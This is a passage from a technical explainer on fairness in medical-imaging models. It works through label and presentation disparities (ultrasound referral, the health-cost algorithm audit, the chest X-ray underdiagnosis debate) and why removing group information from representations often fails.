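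Suppose each of two areas has 1,000 patients, and 20% of them have the disease. In both areas, 10% of healthy patients have something on their scan that looks like a lesion. A lesion is visible in 80% of ill patients in the late-referral area but only 40% in the early-referral area. The label is a confirmed diagnosis, so $Y$ equals $Z$. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Late referral | Early referral |
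|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Have the disease and a visible lesion | 160 | 80 |
| Seem to have a lesion but are healthy | 80 | 80 |
| Risk of disease, with a visible lesion | 67% | 50% |
| Risk of disease, without one | 5% | 14% |

The scanner traces let a model trained by ERM learn each column separately, and both columns are correct as long as the referral policies don't change. But suppose patients in both areas of the target population are scanned at the later stage. The correct risks for the early-referral area would then be 67% for people with a visible lesion and 5% for people without one, but the model would still predict 50% and 14%.

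### Why the training data cannot supply the answer

The sensitive attribute $A$ is the area, the group features $X_A$ are the scanner traces, and the condition features $X_Z$ are what the scan shows of the disease. The mechanism that changes is $P(X_Z \mid Z, A)$, so the selection variable points at $X_Z$:

$$S \rightarrow X_Z \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y, \qquad A \rightarrow X_Z, \qquad A \rightarrow X_A$$

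$X_Z$ is a collider between $S$ and $Z$, so the test for a stable predictor fails. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

$$P^*(Z=1 \mid x_Z, a) = \frac{P^*(x_Z \mid Z=1, a)\, P(Z=1 \mid a)}{\sum_z P^*(x_Z \mid z, a)\, P(z \mid a)}$$

The records contain the disease rate $P(Z \mid a)$. They do not contain $P^*(x_Z \mid Z=1, a)$ for the early-referral area, because nobody there has had a scan at the later stage. The 80% from the other area is one possible value, but others fit the same training data equally well:

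| Lesions visible at the later stage | Risk with a visible lesion | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 67% | 5% |
| 95% | 70% | 1.4% |

The target risk is therefore not transportable without a further assumption, however many records the hospital collects under the present policies.

In the skin-cancer example, one factor corrected the odds for everyone in a group. Here, among early-referral patients, the odds have to double for those with a visible lesion, from 1 to 2, and fall to a third for those without one, from 1/6 to 1/18. With more than one finding, even the ranking of patients within a group could change, because a sign typical of early disease might become less useful at a later stage.

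### Why rebalancing does not help

A model that can distinguish the areas learns a separate risk for each, so the size of the groups makes no difference. If the early-referral area supplied ten times as many records, 800 of its 1,600 patients with an apparent lesion would be ill, which is still 50%. A model that couldn't distinguish the areas would learn a risk of 60% with a lesion and 10% without, if the groups were equal in size. Changing the group sizes would move the 60% figure between 50% and 67%, reaching 67% only if the data contained no early-referral patients.

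Rebalancing the disease rates doesn't work either, because they are already equal. If the hospital counted every ill early-referral patient twice anyway, the model would correctly predict 67% for people with a visible lesion, but its prediction for people without one would rise from 14% to 25%, when it should fall to 5%.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) study this failure in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They consider joint balancing, which weights each record by $P(Y)P(A)/P(Y,A)$ to make label and group independent. The two are already independent in the ultrasound data, so every weight is 1.

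They prove that balancing produces a model that is optimal, and equally accurate however group and label are correlated, if two conditions hold in the original data. Features that depend only on the disease must be independent of the group among people with the same label. All other features must be independent of both the label and those disease features among people in the same group. A lesion whose visibility depends on both disease and area breaks the second condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so breaking one doesn't prove that balancing will fail.

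Balancing failed badly in one of their experiments, in which they trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones in images with a strip of coloured noise at the top. When the colour depended only on the group, balancing raised accuracy for the worst-off combination of label and group from 38% to 84%. When the colour depended on both the group and the digit, that accuracy was 0% after balancing on test images without this joint dependence. This is probably because one of the colours appeared with only one label in training, so the network could predict the label from that colour alone.

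A penalty that made predictions independent of group among images with the same label markedly improved the worst result. But the digits had the same shape in both groups, so the network had a reliable feature to use. The ultrasound model may have no such feature if the lesion itself looks different between groups.

### Using one area's mapping for both

There is an exception. If the target population treats everyone as the late-referral area treats its patients now, the missing distribution may already be in the data:

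$$P^*(x_Z \mid z, a) = P(x_Z \mid z, \text{late referral}) \quad \text{for both areas}$$

With equal disease rates, the late-referral column of 67% and 5% is then correct for every patient. The hospital can train on the late-referral area's records alone, or train on all the records with area as an input and enter "late referral" for every patient at prediction time. The second method works only if the model doesn't also infer the area from the scanner traces.

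The equation assumes more than a common referral policy:

- The disease must look the same in both areas at the same stage. Differences in body size, for instance, could affect how clearly an ultrasound shows a lesion. The hospital can compare patients from the two areas whose disease had reached the same stage at the scan, if the records say so.
- Healthy patients must look alike as well. The hospital can check this now, by comparing the false-positive rates.
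- The disease rates must match, or the hospital must correct for the difference. A policy of early referral probably sends more healthy people for scans, so equal rates are unlikely in practice. If later referral gave the early-referral area a rate of 10%, the correct risks there would be 47% and 2.4%.

The most direct check is a trial of later referral in the early-referral area. About 420 scans would yield 100 patients with an apparent lesion. The assumption would look sound if about 67 of them were ill, but not if only 50 were. The standard error of the proportion who are ill is about 5 percentage points.

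The trial could also make the assumption about ill patients unnecessary, even before the diagnoses arrive. If the disease rate is known and healthy patients look the same as before, then

$$P^*(Z=1 \mid x_Z) = 1 - \frac{P(Z=0)\, P(x_Z \mid Z=0)}{P^*(x_Z)}$$

If 24% of the new scans show an apparent lesion, the risk for these patients is 1 − (0.8 × 0.1)/0.24 = 67%. Unlabelled images can be used to estimate either the disease rate or how the disease appears, but only if the other is already known. The skin cancer example used them to estimate the rate, and this one uses them to estimate the appearance.

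A fair target population needs one referral policy, but it could be either of the two, and for many diseases early referral is better for the patient. If everyone had an early scan, the early-referral column would apply, and ERM would be wrong about the other area instead.

Using the 67% and 5% figures before the policy changes would also be a mistake. Of the 840 early-referral patients with no visible lesion, 120 are ill now. A model designed for later scans would give all 840 a 5% risk. No other model can pick out the 120 if their scans look like those of healthy people, which is one reason better data may be the only remedy. Jones and colleagues think it is unclear whether there is any other general remedy for unfair presentation disparities.

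### An experiment with colour and greyscale images

Hiding the area from the model, if it worked perfectly, would produce the pooled risks of 60% and 10%, which are wrong for both areas in the target population. An older experiment on everyday objects suggests that trying to remove group information can also damage the rest of what a model learns.

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, built a dataset called CIFAR-10S from 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They turned 5% of the images grey in five classes and 95% in the other five. They then tested networks on colour and grey images of every class. Whether an image was in colour helped predict its class in training but not in the test.

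Two of the methods used adversarial training, which trains a second classifier to predict the group from the network's learned features and trains the network to make those predictions less accurate.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% |
| Oversampling the rare combinations | 89.1% |
| Adversarial training, two versions | 83.8% and 84.1% |
| Separate classifiers for colour and grey on a shared network | 92.0% |

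Wang and colleagues blame redundant encoding, in which other features can replace the one that training tries to remove. Even when they trained a network only on colour images, a simple classifier could use the network's features to tell colour from grey with 82% accuracy. They infer that networks separate the two naturally, so preventing this harms the features needed to recognise objects.

Jones and colleagues conjecture that the two kinds of information are hard to separate because turning an image grey changes how the object looks, and so may introduce a presentation disparity as well as a link between colour and class. This is plausible, and it would explain why separate classifiers did best. Some test images are also grey, so the difference in appearance persists in the target population, and a model does better if it takes this into account.

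This explanation is probably incomplete. A network trained only on grey images reached 93.0% on colour images, so the two kinds of image share enough features to allow a result well above 84%. Wang and colleagues also replaced the grey images with pictures from another dataset, which changes more than the colour. Adversarial training then lowered the result by 5 to 6 points instead of 4 to 5, a difference within the margin of error. Jones and colleagues later created a presentation disparity by blurring medical images, and removing group information helped in some datasets.

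### Harmonised scanners and counterfactual images

Researchers have better tools for handling differences between scanners than differences in disease stage. Harmonisation adjusts images, or measurements taken from them, to make those from different machines comparable. ComBat, a common method, shifts and rescales each measurement so that its average and spread are similar across batches, which the user has to define.

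*Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization* (2026) presents a method that chooses the batch variable automatically and leaves the data unchanged when the evidence is weak. In simulations with a known batch effect, it chose the right variable 92.9% of the time. In the 1,236 trials where it did not, it chose a wrong variable 4 times and no variable in the rest.

In the ultrasound data, the scanner and the stage of disease both change with the area, so choosing the right variable is not enough. Suppose lesions measure 12 mm on average in the late-referral area and 8 mm in the other. Harmonising by area could make the averages equal, as if the scanners caused the difference, even though lesions in the other area really are smaller. It would not help with patients whose lesions do not show up yet. To isolate the scanner effect, the hospital could scan some patients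 on both machines on the same day.

Harmonisation is more useful when combined with the late-referral mapping. If a model is trained only in the late-referral area, its training data contains no images from the other scanner. Once the early-referral patients are scanned at the later stage, harmonisation removes the scanner difference, so the hospital can use the model on them.

Another approach is to generate counterfactual images, which show how the same patient's scan would have looked if something had been different. The generator infers the patient's particular features from the real scan, changes the chosen variable and produces a new image. Jones and colleagues called such generators a promising direction in 2023, and several groups have since applied them to scanner differences. *Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses counterfactual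 chest X-rays that change the scanner, add or remove fluid around the lungs, or do both. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that training on counterfactual images made models more robust to changes of scanner, especially for scanners with few images.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tested whether counterfactual images can stop a model from using a shortcut. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in data where it was correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam. They generated the same patients' X-rays as if taken from the other direction and counted how often the classifier's diagnosis changed. Under the strongest correlation, it changed for 59% of images. Adding counterfactual images to the training data reduced this to 11.5%, about the same as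 for a classifier trained without the correlation.

Their method assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both the image and the variables the generator controls. Xing and colleagues think real data probably violate this assumption, and the ultrasound data would violate it if nobody recorded the stage of disease. The generator would learn that ill patients have more visible lesions on the late-referral scanner, so changing the scanner in an image would also change the lesion. Training on these images would amount to using the late-referral mapping for everyone, and would need the same assumptions. Xing and colleagues say their method may still fail if a disease looks different in different populations.

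The hospital needs an image of the same patient at a later stage. The closest work is *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025), which generates brain scans of patients at the age they had reached by a later visit. The model first predicts how the volumes of brain regions will have changed, then redraws the scan to match.

An ultrasound version would have to add a lesion to the scans of about 80 of the 120 ill patients with no visible lesion, assuming that lesions visible early stay visible. If it learned how lesions grow from the late-referral area, it would again rely on the assumption that the disease develops the same way in both places. Repeat scans of early-referral patients would avoid that assumption, but doctors would have to be able to justify delaying treatment.

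## Health costs and chest X-ray diagnoses: when labels mean different things for different groups

In the skin-cancer and ultrasound examples, the labels were correct, and the problem was which people were included in the records or how early they were scanned. An unfair annotation disparity affects the labels themselves. In the best-documented case, the label was health costs.

### An algorithm that predicted costs

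American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so many systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

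The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software computes a risk score from one year's insurance claims, without using race, and the researchers compared it with each patient's health and costs in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

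Their costs, however, were nearly equal. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. The developers had trained the software to predict costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care, even with insurance, and that race also affects how patients and doctors deal with each other. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

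A comparison of average costs would not have revealed this. Black patients cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they also had more active chronic conditions, 1.9 against 1.2.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the following year, which nobody could know in advance, so a retrained model would not necessarily reach 46.5%.

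A second experiment shows what retraining can do. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the hospital's own data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
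| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and predicting the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays raised it by about half. Doctors, who make the final decision about most patients, corrected little of the bias. Of the people who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random.

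The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### The audit as a causal diagram

Here the condition $Z$ is the need for care, the label $Y$ is cost, and the input $X$ is the previous year's claims. Need affects cost, but so does race $A$, which gives the arrow $A \rightarrow Y$. In the target population the label would depend on need alone, so the selection variable $S$ points at $Y$, and no set of inputs can block that arrow. ERM estimated $P(Y \mid X)$ well, but the programme needed a different quantity.

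Leaving race out of the inputs did not solve this, because the claims include past costs. A Black patient and a White patient who both cost $8,000 last year were probably not equally ill. So the example has a presentation disparity as well as an annotation disparity.

### What the model learns when a quarter of the positives are missing

A yes-or-no label makes the error easier to calculate. Suppose a dataset records a quarter of the ill people in one group as healthy, regardless of what their images look like, and makes no other mistakes. Let $r_a$ be the recording rate, the share of ill people in group $a$ who have a positive label. It is 0.75 for this group and 1 for everyone else. Because the mistakes do not depend on the image, $Y$ is independent of $X$ given $Z$ and $A$, and so

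$$P(Y=1 \mid x, a) = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid z, a)\, P(z \mid x, a) = r_a\, P(Z=1 \mid x, a)$$

The term for $z=0$ drops out because healthy people never get a positive label. A model trained by ERM that can recognise the group learns 0.75 times the true risk:

| True risk | Risk learned by ERM | Result at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | Correctly below |
| 60% | 45% | Wrongly below |
| 80% | 60% | Correctly above |
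| 100% | 75% | Correctly above |

The model misclassifies everyone in the group whose true risk is between 50% and 67%. If the dataset had missed more than half of the ill people, nobody in the group would reach the threshold, however clearly their image showed the illness.

In the skin-cancer example, strong evidence in the image could outweigh a wrong base rate, but here the model estimates a risk of 75% even when the image is conclusive. More data of the same kind would only bring its estimate for the patient whose true risk is 60% closer to 45%.

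Dividing the model's output by 0.75 restores the true risk. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as lowering the group's threshold from 50% to 37.5%. But the hospital has to know the recording rate, and as with the Alzheimer's records, it can't work that out from the labels alone. An output of 45% would be corrected to 50% if the hospital believed the rate was 0.9, and to 75% if it believed the rate was 0.6.

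The recording rate must also be the same for every image. Suppose that half of the ill people have mild disease and half have advanced disease, and that the dataset records all the advanced cases but only half of the mild ones. The overall rate is still 0.75. For two patients with a true risk of 60%, one of whom could only have the mild form and the other only the advanced form, the division goes wrong in opposite directions:

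| | True risk | Risk learned by ERM | After dividing by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have mild disease | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Could have advanced disease | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The first patient is still below the threshold, and the second now has too high a risk. A single rate for the whole group can't correct this.

If some healthy people also get positive labels, at a rate $q_a$, the formula becomes

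$$P(Z=1 \mid x, a) = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x, a) - q_a}{r_a - q_a}$$

and the hospital has to know two rates for each group.

### A test set with the same mistakes

A test set from the same source can also make comparisons between groups misleading. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill, and doctors missed the 50 mildest cases in the second group. A perfect model would find all 200 ill people in each group, but 50 of its correct diagnoses in the second group would be counted as false alarms, so it would seem to treat the groups unequally. A model that had learned to miss mild disease in the second group would match every label and seem fair.

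*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) made this point about a prominent study of chest X-rays.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on each of three large American datasets and on all three combined (707,626 images). They studied the label "no finding", which means the record lists none of the diseases in question. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model classes as "no finding".

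In the Boston dataset, MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The Stanford dataset, CheXpert, showed similar patterns for sex and age. In the third dataset, from a government research hospital that selects patients for the diseases it studies, men and people over 80 had the highest rates.

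Groups with more underdiagnosis also had less overdiagnosis: the models found disease in a smaller share of their patients recorded as healthy. Random errors would have raised both rates, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively missing disease in under-served groups. They acknowledged that the labels came from clinical records and might already contain the same bias.

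Bernhardt and colleagues replied that differences in disease rates could produce this pattern even if the labels were correct. Across the three racial groups they compared in CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one threshold for everyone.

Suppose 10% of older patients and 20% of younger ones are healthy. X-rays look clear in 60% of healthy patients, doubtful in 30% and clearly abnormal in 10%. In ill patients, the figures are 5%, 15% and 80%. The model has learned these rates and can estimate age from the image.

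| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being healthy, clear X-ray | 57% | 75% |
| Probability of being healthy, doubtful X-ray | 18% | 33% |
| Ill patients classed as "no finding" | 5% | 20% |
| Healthy patients classed as ill | 40% | 10% |

The last two rows use a threshold of 30%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose their threshold to maximise the F1 score, and any threshold between 18% and 33% does that here if the groups are equal in size. The younger patients are underdiagnosed four times as often and overdiagnosed much less often, although every label and predicted probability is correct.

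Missing diagnoses could lead to the same result. They make a group look healthier in the records than it is, so a model trained on those records will class more of the group's ill members as healthy. If missing diagnoses were the only problem, a correct model would appear to overdiagnose the group, as in the example of the 50 mild cases. The observed pattern does not match this, so either the models learned from biased labels, or the groups really differed in how common disease was, or both. The two error rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

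Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued in their original paper that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if disease rates are not, because a patient whom the model wrongly classes as healthy may wait longer for treatment. In the invented example, the model would misclassify one in five ill younger patients this way. Although these patients face the same risk of delay whatever the cause of the underdiagnosis, the remedy depends on the cause. A different threshold for younger patients would reduce their underdiagnosis in this example but increase overdiagnosis. If the labels were wrong in ways that varied with the image, no threshold would be enough, and Bernhardt and colleagues consider new labels the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one.

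Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also point out practical problems with separate thresholds. The number of thresholds grows quickly when groups overlap, and small groups provide too little data to set them accurately.

*Nature Medicine* published a second critique the same year, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu's *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), and a reply to both. Later studies have examined the labels more directly.

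### Later evidence on the labels

The Boston and Stanford labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) tested whether this software makes more mistakes for some groups. A radiologist read a sample of reports, without seeing the X-rays or any patient information, and judged whether each one indicated no finding. The software did poorly for everyone, with no significant differences by sex or ethnicity. Its labels were worst for patients over 80 and best for those aged 18 to 40.

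These results make the software an unlikely explanation for the higher underdiagnosis of women and Black patients. They don't support that explanation for young adults either, since young adults had the most accurate labels. But the radiologist checked only whether the labels matched the reports. If the doctor who wrote a report had missed a disease, the label would be wrong, but the check would count it as correct.

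Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, avoided the labelling software by studying CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with their reports, without any disease labels. On 666 Stanford test images that radiologists had labelled, CheXzero was about as accurate as three other radiologists, or more accurate, for several diagnoses. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' rates did.

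This is stronger evidence against the models than the 2021 study, because experts labelled the test images by looking at them. But CheXzero learned from doctors' reports, so any disease that doctors overlooked in one group could have affected it. The radiologists were judged against the opinions of other radiologists. If both sets of radiologists tended to miss the same disease in the same group of patients, those being judged would look fairer than they were. The study also applied one threshold to all groups, so differences in disease rates could account for part of the gaps.

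### Reports in two languages

In a hypothetical example from Jones and colleagues, a language model extracts diagnoses from English and Spanish radiology reports to label images. The model was trained mostly on English text and makes more mistakes in Spanish, so the quality of the labels differs between places. An image classifier trained on these labels is not given the reports, but it can identify the place from traces that the scanner leaves in the image.

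Suppose the language model finds every diagnosis in the English reports and 75% of those in the Spanish ones. For two patients with the same X-ray and a true risk of 60%, the classifier would predict 60% at the English-speaking hospital and 45% at the Spanish-speaking one. The pathway is unfair because the language of the report does not affect whether a patient has the disease.

The hospital can measure this recording rate. If someone who reads Spanish finds 200 reports with a diagnosis and the software has labelled 150 of them as positive, the estimated rate is 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.81. The corrected risk for the patient at 45% would then be between 56% and 65%. That person should also check whether the rate is lower for some kinds of report, such as those that describe mild disease in cautious language.

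In this example the correct diagnosis is still in the report, so the hospital could also run better software on all the reports. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) compared several programs for labelling the Stanford reports and found that better labelling led to better image classifiers, as judged by labels from radiologists who had looked at the X-rays.

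### Relabelling to one standard

If a doctor missed the disease or never ordered the test, better software cannot help, and someone has to make the diagnosis again. Jones and colleagues recommend relabelling the data under a consistent policy, which assumes that the new annotators have enough information to recognise the disease and are equally good at it in every group.

Neither assumption is safe for chest X-rays. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from the Boston dataset and 120 from the Stanford dataset. Each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in both datasets. For pneumonia, lung cancer and collapsed lung in the Stanford images, agreement was below 40%. But in about a fifth of cases, one radiologist accepted the label and the other did not, usually because the second saw no disease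 or couldn't make it out.

The two radiologists would therefore have produced different new labels. Some of the original diagnoses may also have been right for reasons the image doesn't show, since the doctors who made them could have known the patient's symptoms. A CT scan or the later course of the disease would be a better standard, provided patients in every group are equally likely to get the scan or follow-up.

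A hospital that can't relabel everything can start by relabelling a random sample from each group. The sample would provide an estimate of the recording rate and a test set without the original bias.

### Choosing a better target variable

Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the label with a variable closer to the programme's purpose and kept the same inputs and training method. The hospital's records already contained this variable, so they did not need new diagnoses. This works if the new variable has the same relation to need in every group.

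The number of active chronic conditions probably meets this requirement better than cost does, but not perfectly, because a condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, as the Medicare figures for Alzheimer's disease suggest, a model trained on recorded conditions will still underestimate their needs, and the audit will understate the gap because it compares recorded conditions. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, though a doctor still has to order them.

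Need may also be the wrong target. The hospital assumes that the sickest patients will benefit most from the programme, but some of them may be too ill for it to help. Predicting benefit means estimating the programme's causal effect, which requires evidence about what happens to similar patients with and without it.

### Correcting for label noise

Label-noise corrections keep the biased labels and model their errors. If the recording rate $r_a$ is known and constant, the hospital can build the correction into training. The model outputs a risk $p(x)$, but the loss compares $r_a\, p(x)$ with the labels. The loss is lowest when $r_a\, p(x) = P(Y=1 \mid x, a)$, so $p(x)$ approaches the true risk.

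The recording rate can sometimes be estimated from the biased labels themselves, if some images in the group leave no doubt that the patient is ill. The model's predictions for those images should equal the recording rate, so if its highest reliable prediction is 75%, then $r_a = 0.75$. But if even the clearest image in the group meant only a 90% chance of illness, the same prediction would imply a rate of 0.83. The method also fails if doctors record disease more often when the image is clear, as they probably do.

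Jones and colleagues cite a more general correction, published by Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum in 2020. They say it relies on assumptions about the class of functions that corrupted the labels, and they think these assumptions may be too strong to justify in practice. The example of mild and advanced disease supports their concern. A correction that assumed a constant rate left one patient below the threshold and overestimated the other's risk, and no one could have detected the mistake from the biased data.

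*Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) instead treats the missing information as a hidden variable. One of its examples is drug crime, where police records hold only arrests and so, like the Florida data on reoffending, reflect where the police patrol. The method trains a neural network to infer hidden causes from all the observed data, then estimates how group membership affected past decisions and outcomes. It doesn't need a specified recording rate, but it assumes that the observed variables are informative enough about the hidden ones and that the model recovers the full joint distribution of both.

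### Leaving out some of the inputs

If only the biased label is available, a model with fewer inputs can be more accurate about the true condition. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove when this happens. Let $g(X)$ be the best prediction of the label from some inputs $X$, and $f(X,W)$ the best prediction when a further input $W$ is available. Then the difference in their squared errors for the true condition $Z$ is

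$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Z)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(g-Z)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(f, Z \mid X)]$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is positive whenever $W$ changes the prediction. So leaving $W$ out is better if, among people with the same $X$, the changes that $W$ makes to the prediction are unrelated to the true condition or go in the wrong direction.

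For instance, suppose that patients have a true risk of 60% and that half of them belong to a group with a recording rate of 0.75, while the other half have correct labels. A model that uses group membership predicts 45% for the first group and 60% for the second. A model without it predicts 52.5% for everyone, which halves the average squared distance from the true risk and puts both groups above the 50% threshold, but makes the prediction less accurate for the group with correct labels.

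Using neighbourhood as an input can distort predictions of reoffending when a model is trained on arrest records. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest. (Past arrests are a collider between neighbourhood and past behaviour.) If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, this person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again, so the model would give the higher risk score to the person less likely to reoffend. If neighbourhood had a strong effect on offending, however, leaving it out would make the predictions worse.

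Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then returned to the care-management programme, using a synthetic version of the original data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 inputs and the other on the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographic variables. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions.

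The hospital still has to judge which inputs carry the bias. It can delete the column for past costs from insurance claims. An X-ray has no column for sex or race to delete, but a network can infer both from the image, so developers who want to keep that information out of a prediction have to change how the network learns.

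## Removing group information from a model: a proof and 660 training runs on medical images

Fair representation learning (FRL) trains a network so that its internal representation of a patient carries no information about the sensitive attribute. Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced it in 2013, and it was first used to make models classify the same share of each group as positive. Researchers have since applied it to medical models with a different goal, which is to improve predictions. In their paper on fair representations, Jones and colleagues prove that FRL can't do this when the test data follow the training distribution, and they use 660 training runs to examine its effect when the distributions differ.

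### How adversarial training works

The usual version is the adversarial training that Wang and colleagues tried on colour and grey photographs. An encoder $f$ turns the input into a representation $R = f(X)$, which is a list of numbers. A classifier $c$ predicts the label from $R$, and an adversary $g$ predicts the group from $R$. Training solves

$$\min_{f,\,c}\; \max_{g}\;\; \mathbb{E}[L(Y, c(R))] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[L(A, g(R))]$$

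The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of hiding the group relative to predicting the label. If training succeeds, even the best adversary can't predict $A$ from $R$ better than by guessing, so $R$ is independent of $A$. Every prediction computed from $R$ then has the same distribution in each group, which is demographic parity.

A class-conditional version requires the representation to be independent of the group only among people with the same label, which leads to equal error rates across groups instead of equal shares of positive predictions.

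### The futility proof

The proof uses mutual information, $I(U;V)$, which measures how much knowing $U$ reduces uncertainty about $V$. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Jones and colleagues want FRL to have two properties:

- **Effectiveness:** FRL removes group information that ERM would have kept. In the training population, $I(A; R_{\text{ERM}}) > I(A; R_{\text{FRL}}) = 0$.
- **Harmlessness:** FRL keeps everything the input says about the label. In the test population, $I(Y; R_{\text{FRL}}) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A)$.

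They also need an assumption about ordinary training. A Markov blanket is a set of input features that makes all the other features irrelevant to the label. They assume that a well-trained ERM model depends on such a set and ignores the rest. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Group features depend on $A$, so a representation that is independent of $A$ cannot use them. It depends on the condition features $X_Z$ only.
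2. ERM uses the group features exactly when they add something about the label to what $X_Z$ already provides, which is when the training data violate the no-bias criterion. So FRL can be effective only if the training data violate it.
3. The information in the whole input is $I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A \mid X_Z)$. A representation that depends on $X_Z$ only has at most the first of these terms. So FRL can be harmless only if the other term is zero in the test data, which means that the test data meet the criterion.
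4. If training and test data have the same distribution, they cannot violate the criterion and meet it at once. FRL is therefore ineffective or harmful.

The brain scans from the earlier example violate the criterion because age changes the risk for patients with the same finding. FRL would be effective there, but it would make the predictions worse.

### Two gaps, and a shorter proof

A representation that depends only on $X_Z$ is not necessarily independent of the group. When $A$ influences the condition or its appearance, the condition features themselves contain information about the group. In the brain-scan example, the finding appears in 19% of the older patients and 11.5% of the younger ones, so a representation that contains only the finding still contains some information about age. To make the representation independent of age, training would have to remove the finding too. The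 model would then predict a risk of 17.5% for all 2,000 patients, which is a worse prediction than the age-blind model's 46% for patients with the finding and 12% for the rest.

This also affects step 2. If the scan fully determined the diagnosis, the data would meet the no-bias criterion, but an ERM model's representation would still contain information about age, because older patients are more often ill. FRL could then be effective on data that count as unbiased under the criterion.

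Step 1 also has an exception. In the ultrasound example, lesions measured 12 mm on average in one area and 8 mm in the other. A network that recognises the area from scanner traces could subtract the area's average from each measurement. The result might be independent of the area even though the network used group features to compute it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that forcing independence can lead to this kind of adjustment, which makes a model treat similar patients from different groups differently.

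The conclusion holds despite both problems, because it can be proved without the division into $X_Z$ and $X_A$. If a representation is harmless on IID data, the exact risk $P(Y=1 \mid x)$ can be computed from it. If the representation is also independent of the group, so is the risk. An ERM model that retains only the risk then has no group information to remove, so FRL is ineffective.

Both proofs assume that ERM retains nothing superfluous. Jones and colleagues accept that a model with too little data might use group features that don't help, in which case FRL could act as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting noise. They doubt this matters for large networks with plenty of data. But Parikh and colleagues found that all their ERM models encoded group membership more strongly than accurate prediction required, so the assumption fails in practice. This raises the question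 of whether removing the excess improves anything.

### What independence costs

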